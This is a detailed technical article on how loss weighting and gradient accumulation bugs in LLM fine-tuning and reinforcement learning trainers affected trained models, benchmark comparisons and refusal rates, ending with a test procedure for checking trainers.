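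## Should every token or every example count equally?

The October 2024 fix gave every token in an effective batch equal weight. In the Hacker News discussion of Daniel and Michael Han's post, the user xcodevn called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug" because it gave every example equal weight.

### Two replies

Daniel Han accepted this description of the weights, but answered that full-batch training already weighted tokens equally. He and Michael Han wrote in their post that gradient accumulation is meant to mimic full-batch training, so it should use the same weights. This shows that the old trainers did not match full-batch training as promised. It does not show which weights are better, because developers could also have made the two match by weighting examples equally in full-batch training.

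Another user, oergiR, denied that there was really a choice. The usual aim in training a language model is maximum likelihood, which means finding the model weights that make the training data as probable as possible. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token losses. Every token loss enters the sum once, with equal weight. Unequal weights, oergiR wrote, raise some probabilities to a power greater than one and others to a power less than one, "fairly arbitrarily". In the example with 10 and 100 targets, the short text's tokens had 5.5 times their correct weight and the long text's had 0.55 times. The faulty program was therefore maximizing this product:

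(probability of short text)^5.5 × (probability of long text)^0.55

But raising a text's probability to the power of 5.5 has the same effect as putting 5.5 copies of it in the dataset, and a developer may have good reasons to repeat some of the data. Suppose half of the examples are classifications with 2 target tokens each and the other half are essays with 1,000. If every token counts equally, the classifications get only 0.2% of the total weight. Someone who cares about both tasks might well prefer to weight examples equally, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as a deliberate option. oergiR's stronger point is that the weighting was arbitrary, since the old trainers did not weight examples equally either.

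### What the old trainers weighted equally

The old loss gave every example the same weight only if each micro-batch held exactly one. Suppose an effective batch contains four texts with 10, 20, 70 and 100 targets. The shortest text's share of the total weight depends on how the program splits the batch:

| Split | Share of the 10-target text |
|---|---|
| All four texts in one pass | 5% |
| 10 with 20, and 70 with 100 | 16.7% |
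| 10 with 70, and 20 with 100 | 6.3% |
| 10 with 100, and 20 with 70 | 4.5% |
| One text at a time | 25% |

With two texts per micro-batch, the share depends on the random shuffle and can fall below the 5% that equal token weights would give. The training objective therefore depended on how many texts fit in GPU memory.

xcodevn's defence does fit people who trained on one example at a time and wanted examples to count equally. For them, the repair replaced one coherent objective with another. But they too should have called the old software faulty, because it would have stopped weighting examples equally as soon as they put two in a micro-batch.

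To weight examples equally, a program has to average the token losses within each example before it combines the examples. Fireworks, a company whose software trains models on its own servers, has a setting that lets developers divide the accumulated gradient by the number of target tokens, by the number of sequences, or by nothing. Its SFT recipe divides by tokens. Its recipe for DPO, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, divides by sequences so that every pair counts equally.

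### The repaired loss also depends on the batch

The repaired Trainer weights tokens equally only within an update, because each update divides by its own number of target tokens. If one update has 1,000 target tokens and the next has 3,000, each token in the first has three times the weight of a token in the second. When the effective batch is one example, the repaired loss is that example's mean, so every example has equal weight.

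With random shuffling, these differences shrink as the effective batch grows, just as differences between micro-batches do. To weight tokens equally throughout a run, a program would have to use the same divisor for every update.

### Three rules for one pair of texts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares three ways to combine token losses. A program can average within each example and then across examples, average over all the tokens in the batch, or divide the summed loss by a fixed constant, usually the number of examples times the maximum length allowed. The table applies these rules to the texts with 10 and 100 targets and mean losses of 3.0 and 2.0, using a maximum length of 100.

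| | Mean per example | Mean per token | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.15 |
| Weight of each token in the short text | 0.05 | 0.0091 | 0.005 |
| Weight of each token in the long text | 0.005 | 0.0091 | 0.005 |
| Short text's share of the total weight | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Weight of each token in the short text if the other text also had 10 targets | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

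The mean per example gives more weight to tokens in short texts. The mean per token and the fixed constant both give each text influence in proportion to its length, and within a single batch they differ only in scale. Across batches, as the last row shows, the mean per token gives a token more weight when the other texts in its batch are short, while the fixed constant gives it the same weight in every batch.

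The drawback of dividing the summed loss by a fixed constant is that an update with few target tokens produces a small gradient, so the model learns less from it. The open model Tülu 3 was trained with a summed loss, which is the same as dividing by 1.

Lambert warns that gradient accumulation can change these results and even reverse the balance between short and long texts. When each micro-batch held one text, the original bug did this by turning the mean per token into the mean per example.

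### A comparison on speech

In *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that each update divides by its own token count. They trained a model with 87 million weights to predict recorded speech, converted into tokens by a program named Mimi. Each batch held 64 pieces of speech with up to 256 targets each.

The researchers shuffled the pieces at random in one setting. In the other, they put pieces of similar length in the same batch during the first epoch, presented these batches in random order, and then returned to ordinary shuffling. Grouping by length raised the standard deviation of the batches' token counts from 3.8% of the mean to 30.9%. When each batch's loss was divided by its own token count, tokens in the shortest quarter of the pieces had on average about 2.9 times the weight of tokens in the longest quarter.

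The researchers trained models in both settings with each divisor, using eight random seeds. They measured perplexity, for which lower values are better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, here computed on speech held back from training.

| Batches | Each batch's own token count | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 31.857 | 31.856 |
| Grouped by length in the first epoch | 31.682 | 31.880 |

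With random batches, the choice of divisor made no difference. This is reassuring for users of the repaired Trainer, at least if their effective batches are about as large as those tested and their texts vary about as little in length.

With grouped batches, the unequal weights slightly improved the model. Grouping lowered perplexity by 0.175, or about half a percent, when each batch's loss was divided by its own token count. When the divisor was a fixed constant, grouping instead raised perplexity by 0.024, which was not statistically significant. Extra weight for tokens in short pieces early in training therefore seems to have helped, so equal token weights in training are not always best, even for a measure like perplexity that counts all tokens equally.

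Two further comparisons support the idea that the weights caused the gain. The researchers repeated the experiment with SpeechTokenizer and EnCodec, two other programs that convert speech into tokens. These produced pieces of much more uniform length, and grouping gave no significant benefit. Presenting the grouped Mimi batches from shortest to longest raised perplexity by 0.120 compared with random order, so starting with short, easy pieces does not explain the gain.

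The improvement is small and comes from one small model, and some of the shuffled runs stopped earlier than the grouped ones. Grouping by length in every epoch raised perplexity to 33.075. Song and colleagues did not repeat that test with a fixed constant, so the increase may have come from the unequal weights or from the lack of variety within each batch.

### Short and long answers in reinforcement learning

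In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of good answers more likely and the tokens of bad answers less likely, so the choice between weighting tokens equally and weighting examples equally also affects the length of the answers the model learns to write.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program calculates an advantage for each answer:

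advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage. It averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so it uses the mean per example.

GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, GRPO discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. For correct answers, it encourages each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that GRPO leads models to prefer short answers when they are right and long answers when they are wrong. They argued that this bias was partly responsible for answers growing longer during training, which other researchers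 had interpreted as a sign of better reasoning.

They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based. All five, including those in TRL and OpenRLHF, divided the loss by the length of each answer, although PPO's formula does not. The researchers guessed that developers had copied this from pretraining. Limozin and colleagues later gave the same explanation for the mean of means in SFT.

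Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a fixed constant. Their reasoning resembles oergiR's. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the model's expected score is also a sum over tokens, with no division by length.

In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, the model trained with GRPO kept giving longer answers even when its scores were improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. But it also omits the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

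Other evidence also links length and correctness under GRPO, though the cause of the link is less clear. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones while Qwen3-1.7B-Base was being trained with GRPO's averaging. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, since they can lead to both long attempts and mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias pushes a model towards shorter answers when it is mostly right and longer ones when it is mostly wrong. However, it describes the effect on GRPO as fairly minor because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance.

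*DAPO* (2025), which ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in the same month as Dr. GRPO, uses the mean per token. It argues that under GRPO's averaging, models learn too little from good long answers, and training does too little to discourage the gibberish and repetition that often appear in very long ones. When the developers added the mean per token, a 32-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 41% to 42%. All their changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. They valued the mean per token mainly because it made training more stable.

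TRL now uses DAPO's loss by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation states that this loss only partly removes the length bias, and that dividing by a fixed constant removes all of it. Some bias remains with DAPO's loss because its divisor still depends on the lengths of the other answers, as in the last row of the table.

### The case for equal weight per answer

Both replacements for GRPO's averaging give long answers more total influence, which can give correct and wrong answers unequal weight. Suppose a group has eight correct answers of 500 tokens each and eight wrong ones of 1,500. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the two sides have equal weight when each answer counts equally. The wrong answers have three quarters of the weight if each token counts equally or if the summed token losses are divided by a fixed constant.

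The imbalance could be worse for AI agents, because a single attempt at a task may include many searches, failures and retries. *EviRover* (2026) argues that weighting every token equally lets a few very long attempts dominate an update, and defends giving each attempt equal weight.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of average by training two models on two sets of mathematics problems and measuring their accuracy on six tests of mathematics and programming. At the end of training, the mean per answer gave higher accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and problem set, by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points, and lower accuracy in the fourth, by 1.2 points. But the mean per token reached a higher peak accuracy during training in three of the four.

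The researchers attribute the mixed results to answer length. The mean per token works better when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong answers have similar average lengths. The mean per answer works better when lengths vary little overall but wrong answers are clearly longer. Their method averages over tokens separately for good and bad answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations.

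*λ-GRPO* (2025) goes further and has the program learn during training how length affects the weights. At least in reinforcement learning, this variety of methods counts against oergiR's view that the weighting is not really a choice.

### The batching error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning programs that average the loss per token can repeat the 2024 error. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, used DAPO's loss but divided only by the number of tokens in each local batch. The paper acknowledges that the loss therefore varied slightly with the local batch size even when the effective batch size stayed the same. *Loss Types*, a page in the documentation for the training framework Swift, defines the DAPO divisor as the total number of tokens on all devices, which avoids the problem across devices.

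Averaging per answer and dividing by a fixed constant are less vulnerable to this error. Both methods depend only on the number of answers, which is usually the same in every micro-batch, so a program can average the micro-batches without changing any answer's weight.

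## How much the error changed trained models

Two research groups studied how the weighting error affected trained models. The first attributed most of a performance gap to the error but did not publish the size of the gap. The second found that the error lowered scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 100 on a set of mostly mathematical tests, a drop that is hard to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs. Nobody appears to have measured the error's effect on safety.

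### The gap that the Tülu 3 developers noticed

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Early in the project, the team noticed a performance gap between SFT models trained with their own framework, Open-Instruct, and those trained on other setups, such as TPUs (Google's AI chips). They concluded that the gap was "largely due to" the way Transformers combined losses. The paper's text describes this as averaging over padding tokens, but the equations give a mean of means over non-padding tokens only.

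Their hardware made the error hard to avoid. They trained the final 8-billion-weight SFT model on 32 GPUs with 128 examples per update, or four per GPU, so the faulty formula averages at least 32 separate means for every update.

The word "largely" allows for other causes, since two frameworks running on different hardware can differ in many details. The variation between the developers' later runs roughly shows how small a gap they could have noticed. Five SFT runs of the 8-billion-weight model with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so a one-point gap would have stood out. Three runs of the 70-billion-weight model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a one-point gap there could have been ordinary variation between runs.

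Lambert and colleagues then switched to a summed loss. They reported that equal token weights generally gave better results on their early mixtures of training data. To choose the other settings, they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the data from their previous project, Tülu 2, with different loss types, learning rates and numbers of epochs. A summed loss with a learning rate of 0.000005 worked best, and training for more than two epochs did not improve results further.

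This comparison does not isolate the weighting error. Replacing the mean of means with a sum corrects the relative weights within each update, but it also makes the gradient much larger and gives updates with many target tokens more influence than updates with few. Trying several learning rates helps with the change of scale, but it cannot show whether an improvement came from the correct weights within updates or from the new differences in influence between updates. A cleaner test would have compared the mean of means with the per-token mean over the whole effective batch, each at its own best learning rate and with several seeds.

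For comparison, in the same project, the average score of an early SFT model ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 depending only on the chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply). An 8-billion-weight model trained on the finished Tülu 3 data scored nearly 12 points higher than one trained on the Tülu 2 data.

### Fixing one bug at a time

Limozin and colleagues ran the experiment that Tülu 3 lacks, though on narrower data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had specialized for mathematics. The training data contained 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The dataset's creators had already removed solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. Each update used 64 examples, and training lasted three epochs.

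OpenRLHF, the framework with the weighting error, relied on DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on several GPUs. DeepSpeed had a separate bug in its optimizer. Limozin and colleagues trained the model with both bugs present, with only one fixed (each in turn), and with both fixed, using three random seeds for each combination. They tested the resulting models on five sets of mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The table gives the average scores and their standard deviations over the three runs.

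| | Mean of means | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer bug present | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

Correcting the weights raised the average by 0.8 points with the optimizer bug present and by 0.6 points without it. Fixing the optimizer raised it by about 5 points, whether or not the weights were corrected. The weighting error therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the 5.7 points lost in total.

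Limozin and colleagues call the improvement from correct weights small but "measurable", but three runs per setting are too few to be confident that it is real. If the runs are independent, the first gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points and the second about 0.3. The two gains average 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.7. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on these tests, but it is compatible with no effect. The optimizer bug's effect is clear, at about ten times its standard error.

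The individual test scores are another reason for caution. About two thirds of the first gain comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where the average score rose from 25.8 to 28.7. That is less than one extra problem solved, and the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 2.4. Scores on two other tests fell slightly. The second gain is spread more evenly, with increases on five of the six tests.

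The second gain is also a better measure of the 2024 error because the two bugs interact. While the optimizer bug was present, only the first micro-batch on each GPU affected the update, so correcting the formula could change the balance between GPUs but not between accumulation steps.

Even the second gain may understate the effect of a complete fix. The pseudocode Limozin and colleagues give for their correction divides by the number of tokens that all the GPUs process in a single pass. It does not sum that number over the accumulation steps, so the program would still average the per-step means. If each of their four GPUs processed one example per pass, this correction would shrink the expected gap from 0.98 to 0.23 on the 1/b − 1/N scale used earlier, rather than to zero.

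Any remaining error probably had little effect on the scores. The same fine-tuning gave an average score of 53.8 ± 0.1 in verl, an independent framework whose developers had corrected the weighting in November 2025, compared with 54.0 in the repaired OpenRLHF.

### The optimizer that used only one micro-batch

DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping AdamW's running statistics in the computer's main memory and having the CPU update the weights. This option is known as CPU offloading. It requires the program to copy the gradients from the GPU to the CPU before each update. With gradient accumulation, the faulty version worked as follows:

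1. The GPU calculated the gradients for the first micro-batch and copied them to the CPU.
2. For each later micro-batch, the GPU added the new gradients to its own running total but did not copy them.
3. The CPU updated the weights with the gradients it had, which were those of the first micro-batch.

With eight accumulation steps, seven eighths of the computation had no effect on the model. If the program reshuffled the data for every epoch, only about a third of the examples would have influenced the weights over three epochs. The run would still have looked normal, because a single micro-batch gives a valid, though noisy, gradient for an update.

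The bug came from an earlier attempt to fix gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* explains that the micro-batch counter ran from 1 to 4 during the first update and from 0 to 3 during later ones, so the program copied gradients at the wrong times. The repair made the counter consistent but put the copying in a branch that ran only when the counter was 0.

Limozin and colleagues date that change to September 2024, a month before Hugging Face fixed the Trainer's loss. A developer who used CPU offloading and updated every library that autumn to get the correct loss could therefore have picked up a much more damaging bug.

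As with issue #24725, someone had noticed the problem long before it was fixed. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, a comment on the original change had pointed it out. Limozin wrote the fix, which copies the gradients after every micro-batch, and DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted it in 2026.

Developers soon fixed two related bugs. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes one of them, in which programs using CPU offloading lost the gradients from every backward pass except the last. This happened when a program ran several backward passes per update while DeepSpeed's own setting for accumulation steps was 1.

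In the other fault, DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across GPUs before adding the last micro-batch, so each GPU updated its share of the weights using only its own gradient for that micro-batch. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* includes a test on a model with about 64 million weights, using two GPUs and 64 examples per update. Over ten updates, the average training loss was 6.896 with micro-batches of 2 examples and 6.999 with micro-batches of 8. After the repair, the figures were 6.9057 and 6.9059. Anyone who had read about the 2024 error would probably have blamed it for the difference before the repair.

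### Why mixed-policy methods looked better than they were

The optimizer bug distorted a line of research on reasoning models. Developers usually train these models in two stages, first by SFT on expert solutions and then by reinforcement learning (RL). Mixed-policy methods combine the two in one stage.

*Learning to Reason Under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, LUFFY, which adds expert solutions to the model's own attempts during RL. ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, using SFT for problems the model fails to solve. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimizes both losses on every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue, and HPT switches to SFT when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail.

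Researchers compared their new methods with ordinary SFT, alone or followed by RL. According to Limozin and colleagues, these researchers ran the new methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. But the SFT baseline for LUFFY came from OpenRLHF with CPU offloading, and Prefix-RFT's developers reused LUFFY's baselines. For their SFT baseline, ReLIFT's developers used LLaMA-Factory, which the same DeepSpeed bug could affect. The bug thus weakened the SFT baselines without affecting the new methods. The weighting error was less one-sided because early versions of verl had it too.

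To show how much this mattered, the next table averages the five methods' published scores over the six tests that Limozin and colleagues used in their SFT experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT with both bugs | 48.3 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| LUFFY | 52.7 |
| SFT with only the optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 53.8 |
| HPT | 53.8 |
| SFT with both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
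| SRFT | 55.9 |
| Correct SFT, then RL | 58.9 |

Every mixed-policy method beats the faulty SFT by at least four points. With both bugs fixed, SFT without any RL does better than ReLIFT and LUFFY, about as well as Prefix-RFT and HPT, and worse than only SRFT. The conventional method, SFT followed by RL, beats SRFT by three points.

The weighting error contributed little to this reversal. Fixing the optimizer alone lifts SFT above ReLIFT and LUFFY. Also correcting the weights moves SFT from just below Prefix-RFT and HPT to just above them, but the differences are too small to rank these three methods.

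SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, its training settings. Fu and colleagues had used a learning rate one-tenth of LUFFY's and ReLIFT's, twice the batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues repeated the SFT with those settings in verl, the average fell from 53.8 to 48.3. The settings therefore lowered the average as much as both bugs together, and about eight times as much as the weighting error alone.

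The main comparison by Limozin and colleagues used six mathematics tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT followed by RL scored 57.0, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. With 50 RL steps instead of 500, SFT followed by RL still scored 55.6 and needed less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT.

The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, while the best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5. Limozin and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards. A model that is weak at mathematics rarely produces a correct answer at first, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. After proper SFT, the Llama model received about 60% of the available reward from the start of RL, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30%.

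A difference in prompts may also explain part of the Llama gap. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the original papers, whose authors used a simpler prompt because they believed Llama could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues had no trouble with the full prompt after correct SFT. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, and these scored 14.4 and 15.6, so the prompt is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

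The paper's reproductions of LUFFY and ReLIFT on the Qwen model also warrant some caution, because each used a single seed and LUFFY averaged 46.3 on the six mathematics tests instead of the published 50.1. This does not affect the overall ranking, since SFT followed by RL also beats the published scores.

The corrected baseline was strong in mathematics, which it was trained for, but it was not better in every respect. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the conventional method averaged 59.9, below SRFT's 62.5. Corrected SFT without RL averaged 52.4, and its score of 24.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, was no better than guessing.

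Some of the original claims do not depend on the faulty baselines. For example, *SRFT* reports a 9.0% improvement over "zero-RL" methods. These methods apply RL without any SFT beforehand, so a bug that weakens SFT does not affect the comparison.

### How far the measurements apply

Limozin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained just two models, both with about 8 billion weights or fewer, and only on mathematics. They could not confirm how the developers of ReLIFT and HPT had run their SFT baselines, and assumed that the same bugs were present. They also did not test a mixed-policy method on a model that had already gone through correct SFT, where it might still help. Their result undermines the published comparisons but does not show that mixing SFT and RL is useless.

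None of the criticised research groups appears to have published a reply. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts the correction and reports that some of the claimed gains over SFT followed by RL were due to bugs. The survey cites the correction but does not replicate it, so the estimate for the weighting error still rests on one dataset and twelve training runs.

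That dataset was probably a mild case, so the 0.7-point drop can't be assumed to be typical of all fine-tuning. The solutions average about 4,200 tokens and none exceeds 8,192, so the longest is at most about twice the average. A general instruction dataset may mix one-word answers with essays, and the faulty weights would then be much further from the correct ones. The Tülu developers trained on mixed data like this, which may be why they noticed a gap without looking for this error.

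On other data, the error could conceivably have helped people who trained on one text at a time, because equal weight per example is sometimes the better choice. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared equal weight per token with equal weight per answer in reinforcement learning (RL) on two versions of Qwen3-8B. Equal weight per token gave better accuracy for the base model, which had only been pretrained, but equal weight per answer did better on most of the datasets for the version already trained to follow instructions. The weighting was deliberate and the training was RL, so these results don't measure the effect of the SFT error, but they are a reason not to assume that correcting the weights always improves a model.

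### Safety and refusal

No published study appears to have tested whether the weighting error made models more or less safe. It may have affected safety, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and there is some evidence that token weights influence the size of this effect.

The closest experiment is in Heimann and Jacob's *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model refused 95.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 81.0% after supervised fine-tuning with equal token weights, averaged over five seeds.

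They then gave half of the total weight to the final answers, which make up about 5% of the target tokens. The fine-tuned model refused 85.7% of harmful requests and solved almost as many problems as before, 67.4% instead of 68.4%. The improvement on harmful requests appeared with all five seeds. It came partly from the model becoming more cautious in general, since refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 7.3% to 10.2%.

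Heimann and Jacob gave each answer token 9.8 times its usual weight and every other token about half, so their weights are about as uneven as the faulty ones in the example with 10 and 100 targets. They shifted weight between parts of a response, whereas the accumulation error shifts it between micro-batches. Their result shows that refusal can depend on token weights, but it does not predict what the accumulation error did.

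An effect is most likely where the training data contains refusals, because a refusal is often much shorter than a helpful answer. Suppose an update includes one refusal of 30 tokens and nine answers of 600 tokens each. If every micro-batch holds one example, the faulty formula gives the refusal 10% of the total weight, while the correct formula gives it 0.55%. Models trained on such data with the old trainers may therefore refuse more firmly than models trained with the repaired ones. This is only a deduction from the formulas, and the effect would also depend on how well a model had already learned to refuse.

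Ordinary training settings can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports tests of Llama-2-7b-Chat after one epoch of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With a learning rate of 0.00002, 16.1% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were highly harmful at a batch size of 128, and 23.6% at a batch size of 16. With a learning rate of 0.00005, the figures were 34.2% and 46.4%.

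The DeepSpeed bug may have had a similar effect, since with eight accumulation steps it reduced a nominal batch of 128 to 16. The comparison is inexact because training with a real batch size of 16 makes eight times as many updates per epoch, while the bug left the number of updates unchanged and discarded the rest of the data.

Chance differences between training runs would make a small effect of the weighting error hard to detect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared three seeds for each of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The share of harmful requests that the models complied with differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. The median spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, so researchers would need about 18 runs with each formula to reduce the standard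 error of the difference to one point.

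## How to tell whether a fine-tune or a trainer is affected

A published model can have the weighting error only if all of the following were true of its training run:

- Each update combined several micro-batches, several devices, or both.
- Those micro-batches or devices held different numbers of target tokens.
- The installed version of the trainer averaged the loss over each of them separately.

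The model is unaffected if any of the statements is false. For example, a developer who processed each batch in a single pass on one GPU got the correct per-token mean even with an old version of Transformers.

### A chat run and a packed run

Suppose a developer trained a LoRA adapter on chat data in September 2024, using the Transformers Trainer on one GPU with micro-batches of one conversation and 16 accumulation steps. This run was affected because Hugging Face did not fix the Trainer until October, and each update gave equal weight to the mean losses of 16 conversations whose replies varied in length. If 15 of those conversations had 300 target tokens each and the last had 20, the short one should have had 0.4% of the weight but got 6.25%. Each of its tokens therefore counted 15 times as much as a token in a longer reply.

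Suppose another developer used the same version of the Trainer but joined all the text into one stream, cut it into rows of 2,048 tokens and masked nothing. Every row had 2,047 targets, so the old formula gave the correct weights however many steps or GPUs the run used. If the developer had instead packed whole examples into rows of 1,900 to 2,048 tokens and padded the gaps, the weights would have differed by about 8% at most. But prompt masking could have made the target counts as uneven as in the chat run, so a model described as "packed" may still be affected.

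### What a model card has to state

An outsider can only decide whether a model had the error if its model card or paper gives these facts:

- the trainer and its exact version, plus the versions of any add-ons that replace parts of it, such as Unsloth or Liger Kernel
- the micro-batch size, the number of accumulation steps and the number of devices, each stated separately
- whether the program packed the texts, and which tokens were targets
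- any custom loss function or label smoothing

The effective batch size alone doesn't show whether a fine-tune used gradient accumulation, because a batch of 16 could be one pass of 16 examples or sixteen passes of one. The exact library version also matters, because neighbouring versions behaved differently. *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer* reports that the inflated loss appeared in version 4.46.1 but not in the development version of 4.47. A model's publication date is a poor guide to the version used, since many developers keep using old ones.

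*torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026), which compares the speed and memory use of three fine-tuning frameworks, is a good example of reporting. It gives the dataset, the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the micro-batch size of 2 and the 8 accumulation steps, and it reports packing as a separate experiment. Some of its runs used a batch of 16 examples without accumulation, because torchtune has an option to update each weight during the backward pass, as soon as its gradient is ready. With accumulation, this option would change the weights after every micro-batch. A single-GPU run that used the option correctly therefore cannot have had the weighting error.

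### Which trainers have been corrected

The table gives the latest documented status of the SFT loss in each trainer.

| Trainer | Status |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Correct on one device since 4.46.0 (October 2024), for models that use the token count. Correct across devices since 4.46.2 (November 2024) with an option that later became the default |
| TRL | Should follow the installed version of Transformers |
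| Unsloth | Correct since October 2024, at first only through `unsloth_train` |
| torchtune | Correct across micro-batches since 25 October 2024, with a further correction for several devices proposed that December |
| verl | Corrected in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF | Not corrected as of April 2026 |
| LLaMA-Factory | Not corrected as of April 2026 |
| Axolotl | Probably follows the installed version of Transformers |

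The information on verl, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory comes from Limozin and colleagues. They submitted a fix to OpenRLHF, so later versions may be correct. The entry for Axolotl is inferred from Obozov and colleagues' description of it as closely integrated with Hugging Face's libraries.

Updating the library did not always fix the error. Someone who upgraded Unsloth in October 2024 but kept the old training command could still have trained with it. In Transformers, the loss is still a mean of means for a model that does not use the token count, and the label-smoothing fault reported in June 2026 affected even models that use the count.

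torchtune's second correction concerned the size of the gradient. mirceamironenco (2024), in *Fix gradient scaling to account for world_size normalization*, changed torchtune to allow for PyTorch's averaging of gradients across devices. Runs on several GPUs shortly before this change probably had gradients that were too small, which AdamW would mostly have cancelled.

Reinforcement learning trainers need a separate check. In January 2026, justinvyu (2026) reported that SkyRL, a reinforcement learning framework, computed its PPO loss as a mean of means. TRL's GRPO trainer can calculate DAPO's loss with or without Liger Kernel, and the two versions divided the loss by different amounts because the Liger version did not receive the token count for the whole batch. A correction by kashif (2026), in *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path*, was still a draft on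 30 May 2026, pending a new Liger release.

Gradient accumulation can still go wrong when target counts are equal. Some programs add the loss from a forward pass through DeepSpeed's wrapper to the loss from a second pass through the model inside it. DeepSpeed divided only the first loss's gradient by the number of accumulation steps, so with eight steps the second loss had eight times the weight it should have. Tanaka's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrected this in August 2026.

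Documentation can help show whether a trainer is affected if it defines the divisor, but testing the trainer is more reliable. Cerebras' *Training with number of tokens loss scaling* specifies a token count that covers all devices and accumulation steps. Hugging Face's page for Transformers 5.7.0 described the divisor as the number of non-padding tokens, while the current page describes it as the number of prediction targets. Those numbers differ whenever a developer masks prompts, so someone who wrote a custom loss from the older description could have chosen the wrong divisor.

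### The batch-splitting test

The test checks whether a trainer produces the same gradient however it divides one batch. It needs only a small model and a few texts:

1. Choose eight texts with very different numbers of target tokens, and mask the prompts in some of them.
2. Load the same starting weights for every run. Switch off dropout, shuffling and gradient clipping, and use 32-bit numbers.
3. Calculate a reference gradient without the trainer, by adding up the token losses of all eight texts, dividing by the number of targets and running one backward pass.
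4. Let the trainer process the texts in one pass, and save the gradient that it gives to the optimizer.
5. Repeat this with two micro-batches of four, four of two and eight of one, and with the texts divided between two devices. Keep short texts together, since pairing each with a long one could hide the error.
6. Compare every saved gradient with the reference.

The comparison should use the whole gradient, not just its norm. Suppose a model has two weights, and its mean gradient is (3, 1) on a text with 10 targets and (−1, 1) on a text with 100. The correct gradient is (−0.64, 1), but the mean of means is (1, 1). Their norms, 1.19 and 1.41, differ by only 19%. But the distance between the gradients is 1.64, or 138% of the correct gradient's norm, because the first weight would move in the wrong direction.

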